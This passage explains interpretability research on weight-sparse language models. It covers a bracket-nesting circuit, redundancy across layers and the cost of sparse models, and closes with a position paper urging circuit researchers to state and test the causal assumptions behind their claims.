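Sparse training did not remove all redundancy. One task is to decide whether a list in Python needs one closing bracket or two. The model does this in three steps:

1. It marks every opening bracket.
2. A head in layer 2 averages these marks over the text so far, which gives a measure of how deeply the list is nested.
3. A head in layer 4 checks whether this measure is high enough for two closing brackets.

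Layer 3 writes almost the same measure as layer 2, to the same place. One of its heads repeats layer 2's computation, and another copies the result. To simplify the circuit, the researchers removed layer 3's contribution and increased layer 2's to make up for it.

They justified this with a test on the training text. Removing layer 3's signal raised the loss by 0.004 nats per token, but replacing it with a rescaled copy of layer 2's signal raised the loss by only 0.0007. Layer 3 therefore adds little information that layer 2 lacks.

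However, removing layer 3's signal without compensating for it makes the model worse. The simplified circuit explains how the model measures nesting, but it leaves out layer 3's contribution in the intact model. The researchers warn that merging parts in this way can hide other computations, and say they merged only parts that seemed redundant.

Their best evidence for the mechanism is that it correctly predicted some of the model's mistakes. Because the head averages over the text, a longer list should dilute the signal. The full model failed to close long nested lists correctly, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. An unmatched opening bracket in a comment also made the sparse model put two closing brackets on a list that needed one.

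These tests change only the prompt, so no ablation can activate a backup. They are good evidence that the intact model uses averaging, but they cannot separate the contributions of layers 2 and 3, because both would produce the same errors.

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, for both training and use. For a given total number of weights, making a model sparser makes it less capable. The researchers have not managed to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable.

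The circuits of a sparse model also don't directly show how an existing, ordinary model works. To connect the two, the researchers trained a sparse model together with maps, called bridges, that translate its activations into those of an ordinary model. They then changed one unit in the sparse model and applied the translated change to the ordinary one. In two early experiments, this shifted the ordinary model's answer in the expected direction, strongly on a task involving quotation marks and less strongly on another task. As with any intervention, the translated change might work through a route that the ordinary model does not normally use.

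### Stating the assumptions behind a causal claim

Many of these problems come from assumptions that papers on circuits don't state. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that a measure such as faithfulness shows what changed in an experiment, but not why that change identifies the mechanism. They want interpretability researchers to state the assumptions their causal claims depend on, as econometricians do.

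They first examined ten papers, including those that introduced the IOI circuit and ACDC. None had a section on such assumptions, although six discussed some of them. Eight relied at least partly on a measure such as faithfulness to support a causal claim, without separately explaining why that measure was enough.

They then had two people independently rate 30 papers, and again found no such section. This second audit is weak evidence because the raters saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, not the full papers. The raters also agreed only 57% of the time on how far a paper disclosed its assumptions. The earlier audit of ten papers is more informative, but one person rated all the papers, and they were not chosen at random. It also contains at least one factual error, describing the IOI study as patching 10 attention heads when the circuit has 26.

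Lin and Liu ask authors to do five things:

1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal.
2. Name the strategy that is meant to establish it.
3. List the assumptions it requires.
4. Test at least one of them.
5. Explain how the conclusion would change if they were false.

One assumption they list for activation patching is "pathway exclusivity", meaning that patching does not activate dormant parallel circuits. A paper on an IOI circuit could state this assumption and test it by holding later heads at their values from the intact run. If the test failed, the paper could still claim that the circuit can do the task, but not that the model normally uses it.
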